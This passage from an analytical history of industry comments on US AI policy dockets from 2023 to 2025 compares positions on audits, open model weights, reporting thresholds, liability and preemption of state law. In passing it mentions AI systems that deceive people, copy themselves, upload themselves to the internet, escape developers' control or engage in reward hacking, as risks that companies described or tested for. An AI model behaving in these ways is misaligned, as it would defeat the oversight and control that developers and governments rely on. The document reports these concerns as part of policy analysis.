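The trade associations had moved a little since 2016, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was content with existing law. In *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), the Chamber asked for "risk-based models and gap filling of existing laws", which acknowledged that there might be gaps, but it still did not want compulsory audits. Goodman listed the Chamber, the Consumer Technology Association and Business Roundtable among those who thought voluntary measures would be enough. Business Roundtable wanted officials to "encourage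 self-assessments by internal teams".

SIIA (2023) wanted the government to match its requirements to each system's risks, and wrote that "we cannot overemphasize the importance of this calibration". This restates SIIA's 2016 argument against universal audits in more positive terms, since calibration would exempt most systems from the strictest duties.

BSA accepted more regulation than the Chamber. In its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, BSA described its members as companies that make software for other businesses. In a separate 2023 docket on a national AI strategy, OSTP asked whether registration, certification or licensing could reduce the risks of AI. BSA replied that it supported a federal law requiring impact assessments from organisations that develop or deploy high-risk systems.

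In an impact assessment, a company examines what a system is for, whom it might harm and how to prevent that harm. BSA was willing to make these assessments compulsory, but companies would normally do their own. The rule would cover both developers and deployers, which suits an association whose members sell to deployers. In the refused-loan example, the developer would assess how it had built and tested the model, and the bank how it planned to use it. Both had already done something similar without noticing the error. An outside auditor might have missed it too, but would have had less reason to assume the other company had checked.

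Companies objected to mandatory audits on practical grounds. The payroll company ADP argued that the field was too new, that formal requirements would soon be out of date, and that laws against discrimination already applied to AI. Google agreed that audits and certifications could provide assurance, but said they were hard to carry out because so many factors affect a system's risks. Both objections have some merit, although companies had been saying since 2016 that AI was too new for binding rules.

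Not all of industry agreed. PwC, an accounting firm, recommended that companies disclose whether an outsider had checked their AI and, if not, explain why. Holistic AI, which sells tools for assessing AI systems, wanted certification for high-risk systems. Firms like these would earn money from required audits, which the Chamber's members would have to pay for.

### The case for enforceable standards

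Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2023) recommended "multiple, overlapping mechanisms" of accountability. If three such checks each miss 20% of serious faults, independently of one another, only 0.8% of those faults get past all three. But if the developer supplies the information for all three, they may miss the same faults, which is a good reason to have checks by people who do not depend on the company.

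The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, wanted mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout an AI system's life. In its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), it argued that accountability measures would have no meaningful effect without "clearly defined legal standards and enforceable remedies". It also asked the United States to support an international AI treaty.

This criticism applied to much of what the developers proposed, and to some of NTIA's questions. An auditor can confirm that a company did what it said it would do, but if the law sets no standard for the company to meet, a bad result has no legal consequences. Three scholars at the Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis wrote that audits might create trust, but with "no guarantee that trust created in this way will be reliable". They wanted strong consumer and civil rights protections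 behind any audit.

Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, went further in a paper that August. They argued that relying on audits would strengthen the largest companies, burden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They were especially suspicious of audits that a company conducts itself or pays contractors to conduct. OpenAI had also acknowledged that the incentives of outside assessors needed more thought.

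### Imbue's count of the docket

The most detailed outside analysis was *Where are the good policy ideas?* by Imbue, an AI company that had submitted its own comment. Imbue counted comments from 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 76 nonprofits, 27 academic groups and 1,262 individuals, plus Durbin's letter and a comment from a congressman. Its total of 83 industry comments is close to NTIA's figure of 48% of about 175, or about 84.

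Imbue found that corporations and industry groups generally favoured self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics were more likely to ask for enforceable legal standards. Corporations that accepted regulation typically wanted it to be narrow. Everyone who mentioned the voluntary NIST framework or a similar standard did so favourably. Of the 52 corporations, 27 mentioned NIST, and these included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and IBM.

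Twenty corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based", and Imbue was the only one that opposed the idea. It argued that risk-based regulation relies on impact assessments and internal controls, "at the expense of tort liability and individual rights". It thought making companies responsible for the consequences of their products would restrain them more than an audit requirement. This position is unusual for an AI company and would expose Imbue itself to lawsuits, which makes its argument more credible. "Risk-based" covers very different proposals. The EU's AI Act is legally binding, while many of the corporations wanted voluntary measures.

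Imbue also suggested deciding when self-regulation works by comparing what companies have an incentive to do with what benefits individuals. Self-regulation is enough if the two coincide. A company that profits from polluting a river needs rules, and an unprofitable public good such as rural broadband needs subsidies. If nobody wants an outcome, preventing it usually falls to government. An AI catastrophe seems to fit this last case because no company would want one, but a company may profit from taking a small chance of one, which makes it more like the pollution case.

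Individuals raised different concerns. In a second study, *The need for trust*, Imbue used a language model to analyse about 1,200 individual comments. The comments were overwhelmingly negative and expressed much more concern about jobs and copyright than about discrimination or uncontrollable systems. Goodman similarly found that around 47% of individuals objected to companies training AI on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. Many also feared that malicious people would use AI for destructive purposes.

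Most of the public pressure in this docket concerned issues other than loss of control, which was raised mainly by a few developers and specialist nonprofits. Besides ARC, the nonprofits included the Center for AI Safety, which proposed that developers of frontier models obtain certification of their information security, safety culture and technical safety before release.

### NTIA's recommendations

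NTIA's March 2024 report made eight recommendations. It recommended that federal agencies develop guidelines for audits and auditors, and that they require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI "as needed". Some systems would need evaluation both before and after release.

NTIA (2024) omitted the qualification from a summary issued with the report, writing that agencies "should require independent audits and regulatory inspections" of high-risk AI. In the full text, it supported mandatory evaluation only "in some circumstances" and acknowledged that some agencies would need new powers to require it.

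NTIA supported the developers who wanted outside testing in principle, but it mostly defined high risk by the harm a system might do to people's rights or safety in a particular setting. This was closer to Google and BSA's approach than to Anthropic's plan to test what a model could do regardless of who used it. NTIA saw merit in adding scrutiny for the most capable models, and noted that an October 2023 executive order already required their developers to make disclosures to the government.

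None of the eight recommendations called for licences to train models. NTIA wanted the government to build expertise to serve every sector, "whether located in existing agencies or new bodies", and so avoided choosing between the regulator Microsoft favoured and the hub Google favoured. It suggested that this central staff, among other tasks, keep registries of high-risk AI systems, of audits and of incidents in which AI had caused harm.

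NTIA decided even less about liability. After asking 34 questions and receiving more than 1,400 comments, it called for agencies to work with interested parties to recommend how existing liability rules apply to AI, and to consider additional rules where necessary. The government still had no position on whether the developer or the deployer should be liable.

NTIA's final recommendation was to require federal suppliers, contractors and grant recipients to adopt sound practices for governing and checking the AI they use in federally funded work. Officials could do this through the government's own spending, without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry.

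## 2023 to 2024: Federal purchasing, open model weights and reporting rules

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required OMB to write rules for the government's own use of AI, NTIA to report on open-weight models, NIST to write guidance for developers, and the Commerce Department to collect information about the largest models. Companies had been able to support testing in general terms in the accountability docket a few months earlier, but now they had specific deadlines and thresholds to comment on.

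### The government as a customer

On November 1, 2023, OMB published a draft memorandum on agencies' own use of AI. Its 2020 guidance had covered how agencies regulate private companies. *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) invited comments on the draft until December 5. OMB received 208 written submissions, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

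The strictest rules, which OMB called minimum practices, applied to AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency would have to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and get a review from officials who had not helped develop it. Afterwards it would have to monitor the system and train the staff who used it. If the system affected people's rights, the agency would also have to check for discrimination and let people appeal to a human. An agency that had not done this by August 1, 2024 would have to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver.

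OMB can't give orders to companies, but these duties would affect them through contracts. Suppose a federal housing agency buys the credit-scoring model from the refused-loan example. To write its impact assessment, the agency needs to know what data the model was trained on, and only the developer can provide that information. The agency would therefore require it in the contract, and a developer that refused would lose the sale. The guidance might affect the private sector, including government contractors, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2023). The woman whose application the model rejected could appeal to a person who might spot the error, but she would have no new right to compensation because the draft dealt with testing and oversight rather than liability.

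The trade associations whose members sell to the government responded politely to the draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) appreciated OMB's acknowledgement that AI was already making the government more efficient. TechNet (2023) wrote on behalf of both developers and deployers. SIIA predicted in its *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023) that the executive order behind the draft would have a significant impact.

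OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. OMB kept the main practices, including the independent review, but moved the deadline to December 1 and narrowed the definition of AI that affects rights. The draft had covered AI whose output was a basis for a significant decision, while the final version covered AI only if its output was a "principal basis". An AI score that a caseworker reads alongside ten other documents may therefore fall outside the rules. OpenAI had asked EU officials for a similar limit on hiring tools in 2022. Agencies also wanted more time and fewer covered systems, so these changes are weak evidence of industry influence.

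In the same month, OMB opened a separate request on buying AI, in which it asked which tests vendors should run and which the agencies should run themselves. In the resulting memorandum, M-24-18, issued that autumn, OMB told agencies to obtain the documentation they needed for the minimum practices, avoid depending on one vendor, and stop vendors from training models on non-public government data without permission.

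In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revise both memoranda. BSA (2025) wrote to OMB that March, asking for "one, consensus- and risk-based framework" for every agency. A single framework would let a vendor that sells the same product to twenty agencies describe the risks once. BSA also wanted agencies to keep strengthening their AI governance.

OMB replaced the memoranda in April. In the successor to M-24-10, OMB promised "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy" and merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". Despite the change of administration, agencies still had to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and offer appeals. They no longer had separate duties to look for discrimination and to let people opt out of AI decisions. The new purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, kept the limits on training with government data and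 added a preference for American AI.

### The open-weights docket

In February 2024, NTIA (2024) requested comments by March 27 on the benefits and dangers of making the weights of "dual-use foundation models" widely available. The executive order used this term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. NTIA counted 332 comments, while Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362.

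A company that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. For example, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted hackers backed by foreign governments who were using OpenAI's models to help with cyberattacks. If the weights had been public, OpenAI wrote, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without contacting the company.

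Meta (2024), which had released the weights of its Llama 2 model, made the longest case for openness. It argued that outsiders find and fix flaws that a company's own staff miss, and said that developers had reported dozens of bugs and suggested improvements since the release. It also argued that secrecy gives only an "illusion of security", because someone may steal or leak the weights of a closed model. But publishing the weights guarantees that outsiders will have them, while withholding them leaves only a risk that they will. The possibility of theft or leaks is therefore a poor reason to publish weights, though it is a good reason to test closed models as though their weights might become public, which Meta also recommended.

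IBM, which had founded the AI Alliance with Meta to promote open development, took the same side. According to the Open Source Initiative, IBM asked NTIA to protect the benefits of open innovation for safety and competitiveness. The venture capital firm a16z was more combative, warning NTIA about AI companies that exaggerated the risks of open models to escape competition. The Open Source Initiative's list is selective and has no entry for Anthropic, which had told NTIA in 2023 that sharing weights with outside testers would make theft easier.

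According to Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework*, Microsoft wanted "clear and consistent" definitions so that officials could target the features that create risk, such as how easily users can modify a model. It suggested using voluntary frameworks while international standards were being developed. In 2023 Microsoft had supported licences for highly capable models.

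### Marginal risk

Many commenters wanted NTIA to judge open models by the marginal risk of releasing them, which Stanford HAI (2024), a university research institute, defined as the increase in risk relative to closed models or to older technology such as search engines.

For example, suppose 20 in every 10,000 people who try to make a certain toxin succeed with textbooks and a search engine. With a closed model that refuses most of their questions, 21 succeed. With an open model that someone has modified so it no longer refuses, 26 succeed. The marginal risk of releasing the open model is 6 in 10,000 compared with textbooks and a search engine, since 20 of the 26 would have succeeded without AI. Compared with the closed model, it is 5 in 10,000.

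Comparing a model's risk with that of existing sources is a sensible way to stop officials from banning it for repeating what is in a library. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) used search engines, which criminals have had for decades, to make this point. OpenAI reported that its own study of GPT-4 found no significant marginal risk of helping someone create a biological threat. The study compared people who had only the internet with people who also had GPT-4. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so a real but modest effect is possible.

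Meta used the example of phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to obtain passwords or money. It argued that language models do not necessarily increase this danger, because criminals can already write such emails and the harm occurs only when somebody falls for one. But a model that makes convincing emails easier to produce can increase the harm by letting criminals send more of them, even if each email is no better than before. Meta's suggested remedies, better filters and stronger authentication, would help in either case.

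Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a growing risk. If each of ten successive models lets 3 more people in 10,000 make the toxin, each comparison shows an increase of only 3, but together the ten releases raise the number from 20 to 50. Google warned about such cumulative effects. It also warned that a developer might release a model on the "false premise of limited marginal risk" and users might later discover new abilities in it. A company that sells access can then change or withdraw the model, but Google noted that publishing weights is usually irreversible.

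### Dangerous models that did not exist yet

None of the large developers thought the open models of 2024 were catastrophically dangerous, but they disagreed about what to do before models that dangerous arrived.

Google went furthest in its comment to NTIA, describing "extreme risks" from future models that could become skilled at manipulation, deception, cyberattacks or copying themselves. It said that some of these models should face "a strong presumption against making their weights openly available". Google was asking NTIA to prepare for capabilities that nobody had yet seen, whereas in 2021 it had told NIST to concentrate on risks that developers could effectively estimate, and had warned about unfounded fears.

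The difference arose partly because NTIA had asked about dangerous models, while NIST had asked about trustworthy ones in general. Google had also started to test for these dangers. Before releasing Gemma, its small open models, it checked whether they could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or replicate on their own. It trained a version to misbehave to find the upper limit of what the model could do, and found nothing alarming. The policy also suited Google's business. The company gave away Gemma but sold access to Gemini, its most capable model, so a presumption against releasing the best models would have constrained Meta more than Google.

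OpenAI was more tentative about catastrophe, writing that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent". It described its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy under which the company itself rates each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomous operation. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model rated high unless safeguards reduced the risk to medium, and not to train a model rated critical without such safeguards.

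Meta had also tested whether Llama 2 could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and had hired outside experts to examine chemical and biological risks in later models. It had withheld the weights of Audiobox, a speech-generation model, partly because people might use it to impersonate others. Yet when NTIA asked which risks were most severe, Meta named American restrictions on open models, which it said would let other countries take the lead. That risk is mainly economic and geopolitical, although Meta also feared that models reflecting the values of authoritarian governments would spread.

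### Testing before release

OpenAI wanted developers to assess catastrophic risk before releasing any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, whether or not they published the weights. It wanted tests of open models to cover the changes a malicious user might make, such as further training. It thought smaller developers should be exempt, because the tests could take up much of their budget and their models were much less likely to be dangerous.

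OpenAI no longer mentioned licences, which it had supported nine months earlier for future generations of models. The omission is more revealing because NTIA had specifically asked about legal and regulatory mechanisms. OpenAI now praised the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. It still accepted that developers of expensive models should test them, but no longer proposed that the government enforce this.

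Meta said that until experts agreed on how to measure the risks, it was "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks". It called red teaming important but costly, citing a range of $10,000 to $85,000 for an ordinary security test. In the same comment, Meta cited estimates that training the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. Testing a large model costs far more than an ordinary security test (more than 350 people took part in the red teaming of Llama 2), but even a hundred times the top of that range would be under 1% of the training cost. Cost is therefore a poor argument for exempting Meta, though a good one for exempting small developers, as OpenAI proposed. Meta's argument that a compulsory test might soon be out of date was stronger.

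To make the rules more precise, Google suggested that governments, developers and outside experts work out which abilities would make a model dangerous and set thresholds for them. A model that crossed a threshold would need extra tests or tighter security, and beyond a certain point the developer should not release the weights. Google wanted these limits to be set with help from governments and civil society, "not by labs alone". It also suggested that developers first offer their most capable models through their own servers for an extended period, and consider publishing the weights only if no major safety incident occurred.

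Several companies and associations disliked the simpler alternative of regulating models by the computing power used to train them. Meta wrote that computing power was "not a useful proxy for risk over time", since small models with specialised training could also be dangerous. Google made a similar point, though it accepted computing power as a supplementary measure for frontier models. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, also objected to measuring risk this way and complained that NTIA had allowed too little time for comments. OpenAI's cost threshold has the same weakness as one based on computing power.

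### Who pays when nobody can recall a model

Google wanted the company nearest to the final use of an AI product to bear liability in most cases. The company that serves the final user can see what people do with an open model, but the model's developer can't. Google had held much the same view since 2019, but now also argued that clear protection would encourage developers to keep investing in open models. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, also wanted obligations to focus on deployers.

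ITI, the technology trade association, argued that developers, deployers and users should share responsibility for open models because developers have little control over them after release. It wrote that "developers are not able to retract said model", even when people are using it maliciously, as quoted by Communications Daily. The same fact could instead support placing the responsibility on developers, since they have full control before release. A carmaker that had no way to recall its cars would have more reason to test them before sale, and nobody else would be able to.

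Google's rule works well if the bank in the refused-loan example downloads an open model and adapts it to score mortgage applicants. The bank chose the use and could test the result, so it seems reasonable that it should pay the $15,000. The rule works badly for deliberate misuse. Suppose a criminal removes a model's safeguards and uses it to disable a hospital's computers, causing $5 million of damage. The criminal is the party closest to the end use, but the police may never find them. In that case, the hospital or its insurer bears the loss unless the developer has some duty to the victims. Google partly recognised this problem, because it also wanted arrangements to ensure that developers follow good safety practices, but it did not say that developers who ignored those practices should pay.

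Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, told reporters that developers should be responsible for AI's consequences for society. The consumer group Public Knowledge wanted to hold AI developers to a "higher standard of accountability" than other software companies. According to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024), the group would have given developers of closed models heavier responsibilities, with a possible safe harbour linked to testing and certification. A safe harbour would encourage companies to test without requiring it, although its value would depend on how demanding the tests were. Public Knowledge and Google agreed that open-weight developers should carry less liability than some others. Google's reason was that these developers lose control of their models, but that loss of control also makes the models risky.

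NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to develop the ability to monitor their risks. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA's recommendations for gathering evidence included encouraging standards and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures. Meta and IBM got the immediate result they wanted. NTIA also took account of Google's concern about future models, because it left the government free to impose restrictions if the evidence changed.

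### NIST's draft on misuse

That same month, the US AI Safety Institute published draft voluntary guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The institute recommended that developers predict how people might misuse a model, protect its weights from theft, measure the risk, deploy the model only once they had managed that risk, and monitor for misuse after release. The guidance was closer than the OMB or NTIA documents to what Anthropic had requested in 2023, because it concerned what a model could do regardless of who used it.

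The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the year before, called the draft guidance on misuse "an important step" and welcomed its focus on frontier models. The Forum based its comments on points its members agreed on, and those members by then included Meta. Companies that disagreed about releasing weights could therefore jointly support the guidance, at least while it remained voluntary.

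SIIA wanted the institute to admit how little anyone could measure. It suggested labelling a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for it. That would have been more honest than implying that a reliable test existed, but it would also have given developers an easy excuse for not following the practice, since the tests for the worst dangers were among the least mature. SIIA's other main criticism was that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

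Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, contrasted the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft on managing misuse risk with NTIA's report, which had weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open models. The institute gave marginal risk more emphasis in its second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which it issued for another round of comments in January 2025.

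### Reporting large training runs

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed binding requirements on September 11, 2024. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies would have to tell the government about very large models and computing clusters. The process had two steps:

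1. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it was training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also report computing clusters above a certain size.
2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions could cover its security measures and the results of its safety tests.

Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the threshold for clusters as 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between the machines. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days, but in practice it would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

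The proposal set no safety standard, so a company with worrying test results would have to disclose them if asked but could still release the model. It was much less strict than the licensing OpenAI and Microsoft had supported in 2023 and close to the registration Anthropic had proposed, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The bureau asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and how it would store companies' information, according to Mondaq (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the bureau had not justified quarterly reporting, and asked for annual reports instead. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) supported the aim of making powerful models safe and reliable, but called for reports once or twice a year and "necessary safeguards" for the process. Confidentiality was a reasonable concern, because the answers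 could reveal a company's plans and security weaknesses to anyone who stole them.

The request for annual reports would have weakened the rule because a company could have planned and trained a large model between reports. Suppose a company reports on January 1 and lists its plans through the end of June. In July it decides to train a larger model, which it finishes in October. Under quarterly reporting, the government would learn about the model by early October at the latest. Under annual reporting with the same six-month horizon, it wouldn't find out until the following January, possibly after the model was on sale. Reporting twice a year would reduce such delays but not eliminate them, unless companies also had to report sudden changes of plan.

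Google and Meta both belonged to CCIA, but its letter does not show which members wanted fewer reports. The open-weights docket shows the two companies' own views on thresholds more clearly. Google had supported independent risk assessments in 2023, yet in March 2024 it preferred thresholds based on capabilities, with computing power as a secondary factor. Meta, which also supported testing in principle, rejected computing power as a measure of risk. Anthropic had suggested the figure only as an interim measure.

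President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

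## 2025: The AI Action Plan docket

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's executive order, President Trump signed one of his own that called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. OSTP then asked the public what the plan should contain. The National Science Foundation published the request on February 6, and comments were due March 15. OSTP's principal deputy director, Lynne Parker, called the plan "the first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance" (quoted in Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*).

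In its 2023 request, OSTP wanted a strategy to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI". The word "risks" appears once in the 2025 request, in a list of about twenty suggested topics that includes chips and export controls. NTIA asked the public 34 questions in 2023, but the 2025 request had none and only invited proposals for "concrete AI policy actions".

Companies answering such an open invitation chose their own subjects, so their letters are fairly good evidence of their priorities. But respondents also knew what the administration wanted to hear. Vice President Vance had attacked European limits on AI in a speech in Paris that February. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, quoted the speech in his letter, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *USCC AI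 Action Plan 31425* (2025) quoted it too. IBM (2025) quoted a sentence from the request itself and said it "wholly supports" that view.

The NITRD NCO published 10,068 responses on April 24, few of them from industry. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to sort them and attributed 9,313 to individuals in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). More than 90% of the individuals' responses were very short and negative, and about 95% dealt with copyright. The remaining 755 responses match the number of organisations in a separate analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

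### Weapons, hackers and China

The large developers still acknowledged catastrophic risk, but they now described it as a national security problem. Lehane said frontier models increase the danger from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google said the government should be able to test models for the same dangers.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that its work focused mainly on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Through the Forum, Meta and Amazon endorsed concerns that were less prominent in their own letters. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard study of the docket (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), reports that Meta wrote mainly about open models and Amazon about energy and computing infrastructure. Microsoft warned of "emerging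 threats" from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

By 2025, companies had almost stopped mentioning loss of control in their comments. In 2024 OpenAI had told NTIA that it rated its models for persuasion and autonomous operation as well as for weapons and cyberattacks, and Google had warned about models that deceive people or copy themselves. Neither company raised these dangers in 2025. Anthropic came closest to doing so when it asked the government to study what security might be necessary to keep "sufficient control over" highly autonomous models. In 2023 it had wanted tests of whether a model could upload itself to the internet.

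Anthropic (2025) gave the most specific evidence of danger. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The company found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the US and UK government institutes. The admission deserves weight because few companies tell officials that their main product is becoming more dangerous, but it also supported Anthropic's requests for government testing and tighter export controls.

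Anthropic had also tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. R1 answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm. Anthropic did not think R1 contained enough knowledge to be a direct threat to national security. It worried that a later model might answer such questions just as readily and with more knowledge. Anthropic expected AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

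OpenAI's most detailed description of a dangerous model was also about R1. Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that the models were more willing to explain identity fraud. These claims may well be true, but they are complaints about a competitor and required no concession from OpenAI.

There were good reasons to discuss these dangers in terms of national security. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that the government has intelligence and expertise on CBRN weapons "that does not exist outside of government". A company can't properly test whether its model would help build a nuclear device if the relevant facts are secret. Discussing the dangers this way also supported the case against state regulation, because national security is a federal responsibility. Google called legislation on frontier models "properly a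 federal prerogative". Accidents that involve no enemy, such as the reward hacking that Google's researchers described in 2016, are harder to describe as national security threats.

Google also complained that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". A year earlier it had warned NTIA about "extreme risks" from future models. That warning was about publishing the models' weights, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. But Anthropic's test results suggest that the evidence of danger had grown in the meantime, so new evidence is unlikely to explain Google's change of tone.

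The rest of the industry wrote about other risks or played down risk. According to IAPP, IBM wanted policymakers to concentrate on AI that makes a "consequential decision", meaning one with significant legal or material effects on a person. That would include the refused loan but not a model that helps someone make a toxin. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objected to rules based on "speculative fear", as quoted by Carvão and colleagues.

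### Testing by invitation

OpenAI wanted the Commerce Department to give companies a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps by "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies could work with it "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about new capabilities and could test models on secure premises. In return, companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts and relief from some state laws. In 2023 OpenAI had been willing to make risk assessment a condition of a licence for its most capable future models, but by 2025 it wanted the government to reward cooperation rather than require it.

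Google asked the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for major risks, write security guidelines and help a private testing industry develop. It also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. Under this plan, an American developer would show that it had worked with the US government on narrow scientific tests for national security risks, and other countries would accept the result instead of running their own tests.

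This would save a lot of duplicated work, and it makes particular sense for weapons, since few governments have the expertise to test for them. But other countries would have to put a lot of trust in an American test that no American law required and whose details might be classified. Google supported independent risk assessments of high-risk systems in 2023, but in 2025 it asked for voluntary evaluations and said governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models.

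Microsoft called for licences for highly capable models in 2023, but Carvão and colleagues describe its 2025 letter as favouring regulation under existing law, with voluntary frameworks and a well-funded NIST. They also report that Amazon wanted "appropriate risk-based governance practices" developed with federal agencies.

BSA's position also seems to have shifted. In 2023 it supported a federal law requiring impact assessments for high-risk AI, but Carvão and colleagues place it among the supporters of voluntary accountability in 2025. In its own summary, BSA (2025) put federal agencies' "trustworthy and secure adoption of AI" first, and those agencies are customers of its members. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits, though IAPP reports that it accepted some duties to disclose when a company uses AI and how the developer trained it.

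The U.S. Chamber of Commerce hardly changed its position from 2023. It again said the government should list existing laws, look for gaps and fill them according to risk.

Anthropic was the exception, writing that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". Because the government would first need the staff and equipment to gather and debate such evidence, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, build on the institute's testing agreements with companies, and have NIST and the security agencies develop a full set of national security tests.

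The sentence is more cautious than it first appears, because Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. It had just reported worrying results from its own model, but it did not say whether those results met the condition. It had also softened its position since 2023, when it wanted the government to "mandate external red teaming" once good outside testing existed. In 2025 the possible duty was for developers to test their own systems, and Anthropic wanted officials to "encourage" companies to disclose their methods, which it had earlier proposed to require. Even so, it was volunteering for a legal duty in a docket whose stated purpose was to prevent burdensome requirements.

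Some commenters outside the technology industry wanted firmer rules. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for legislation on large models that could threaten national security, and thought most smaller systems were relatively harmless. The Center for Democracy and Technology wanted standards to address both present harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and catastrophic ones.

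### One national rule, or none

Most of the industry asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, though Anthropic made no request about state law. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and warned that a "patchwork of regulations risks bogging down innovation". Carvão and colleagues report that Meta feared an "unworkable regulatory environment". They also cite Andreessen Horowitz, which argued that the federal government should take the lead because the market for AI models is national, and BSA, which warned about conflicting rules from "each regulatory agency and all 50 states".

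The number of bills exaggerates the problem. IAPP noted that not all of them placed requirements on private companies, and legislatures pass only a fraction of the bills they consider. The complaint is fair when two states have incompatible requirements, but if one state is just stricter than another, a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere, at a cost.

The effect of preempting state laws depends on what replaces them. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft supported federal licensing, which could have set a demanding national standard. In 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal programme in place of state regulation of "frontier model security". As an example of such regulation, it cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models that the state's governor had vetoed in 2024. If a state passed a similar law, a company that joined OpenAI's programme would avoid a binding duty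 and take on no new one. OpenAI noted that preemption would need an act of Congress.

The proposals also differed in scope. OpenAI's covered state rules on the security of frontier models, and Google's covered state laws that affect frontier models. Neither was clearly aimed at state laws on credit scoring, such as one that might help the woman who lost her $15,000 deposit. In June 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business groups went much further, writing to the Senate in support of a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules. The moratorium could have blocked a state from making developers strictly liable for her loss. Congress left it out of the budget bill that summer.

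The American Bankers Association wanted a federal law for a different reason. According to IAPP, it thought that without standards, AI companies would scramble like "crabs in a bucket" to gain an edge over one another, and it offered the close supervision of banks as a model. Banks already follow strict rules, so they have more to gain than developers do from a federal law that contains real duties. The two groups could therefore both ask for a single national standard but want different rules in it.

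### Who answers for misuse

Several companies raised liability without being asked. Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's lifecycle should be responsible for that step, including "any associated liability". It also wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

The general rule does not make clear who is liable for the refused loan. The developer controlled the training in which the model learned to misread self-employed people's income, so the developer might owe the $15,000. But Google also wrote that deployers are often best placed to understand the risks of a particular use, which suggests that the bank should owe it. In 2024 Google had wanted the company nearest to the final use to be liable in most cases, so the new rule is slightly less favourable to developers.

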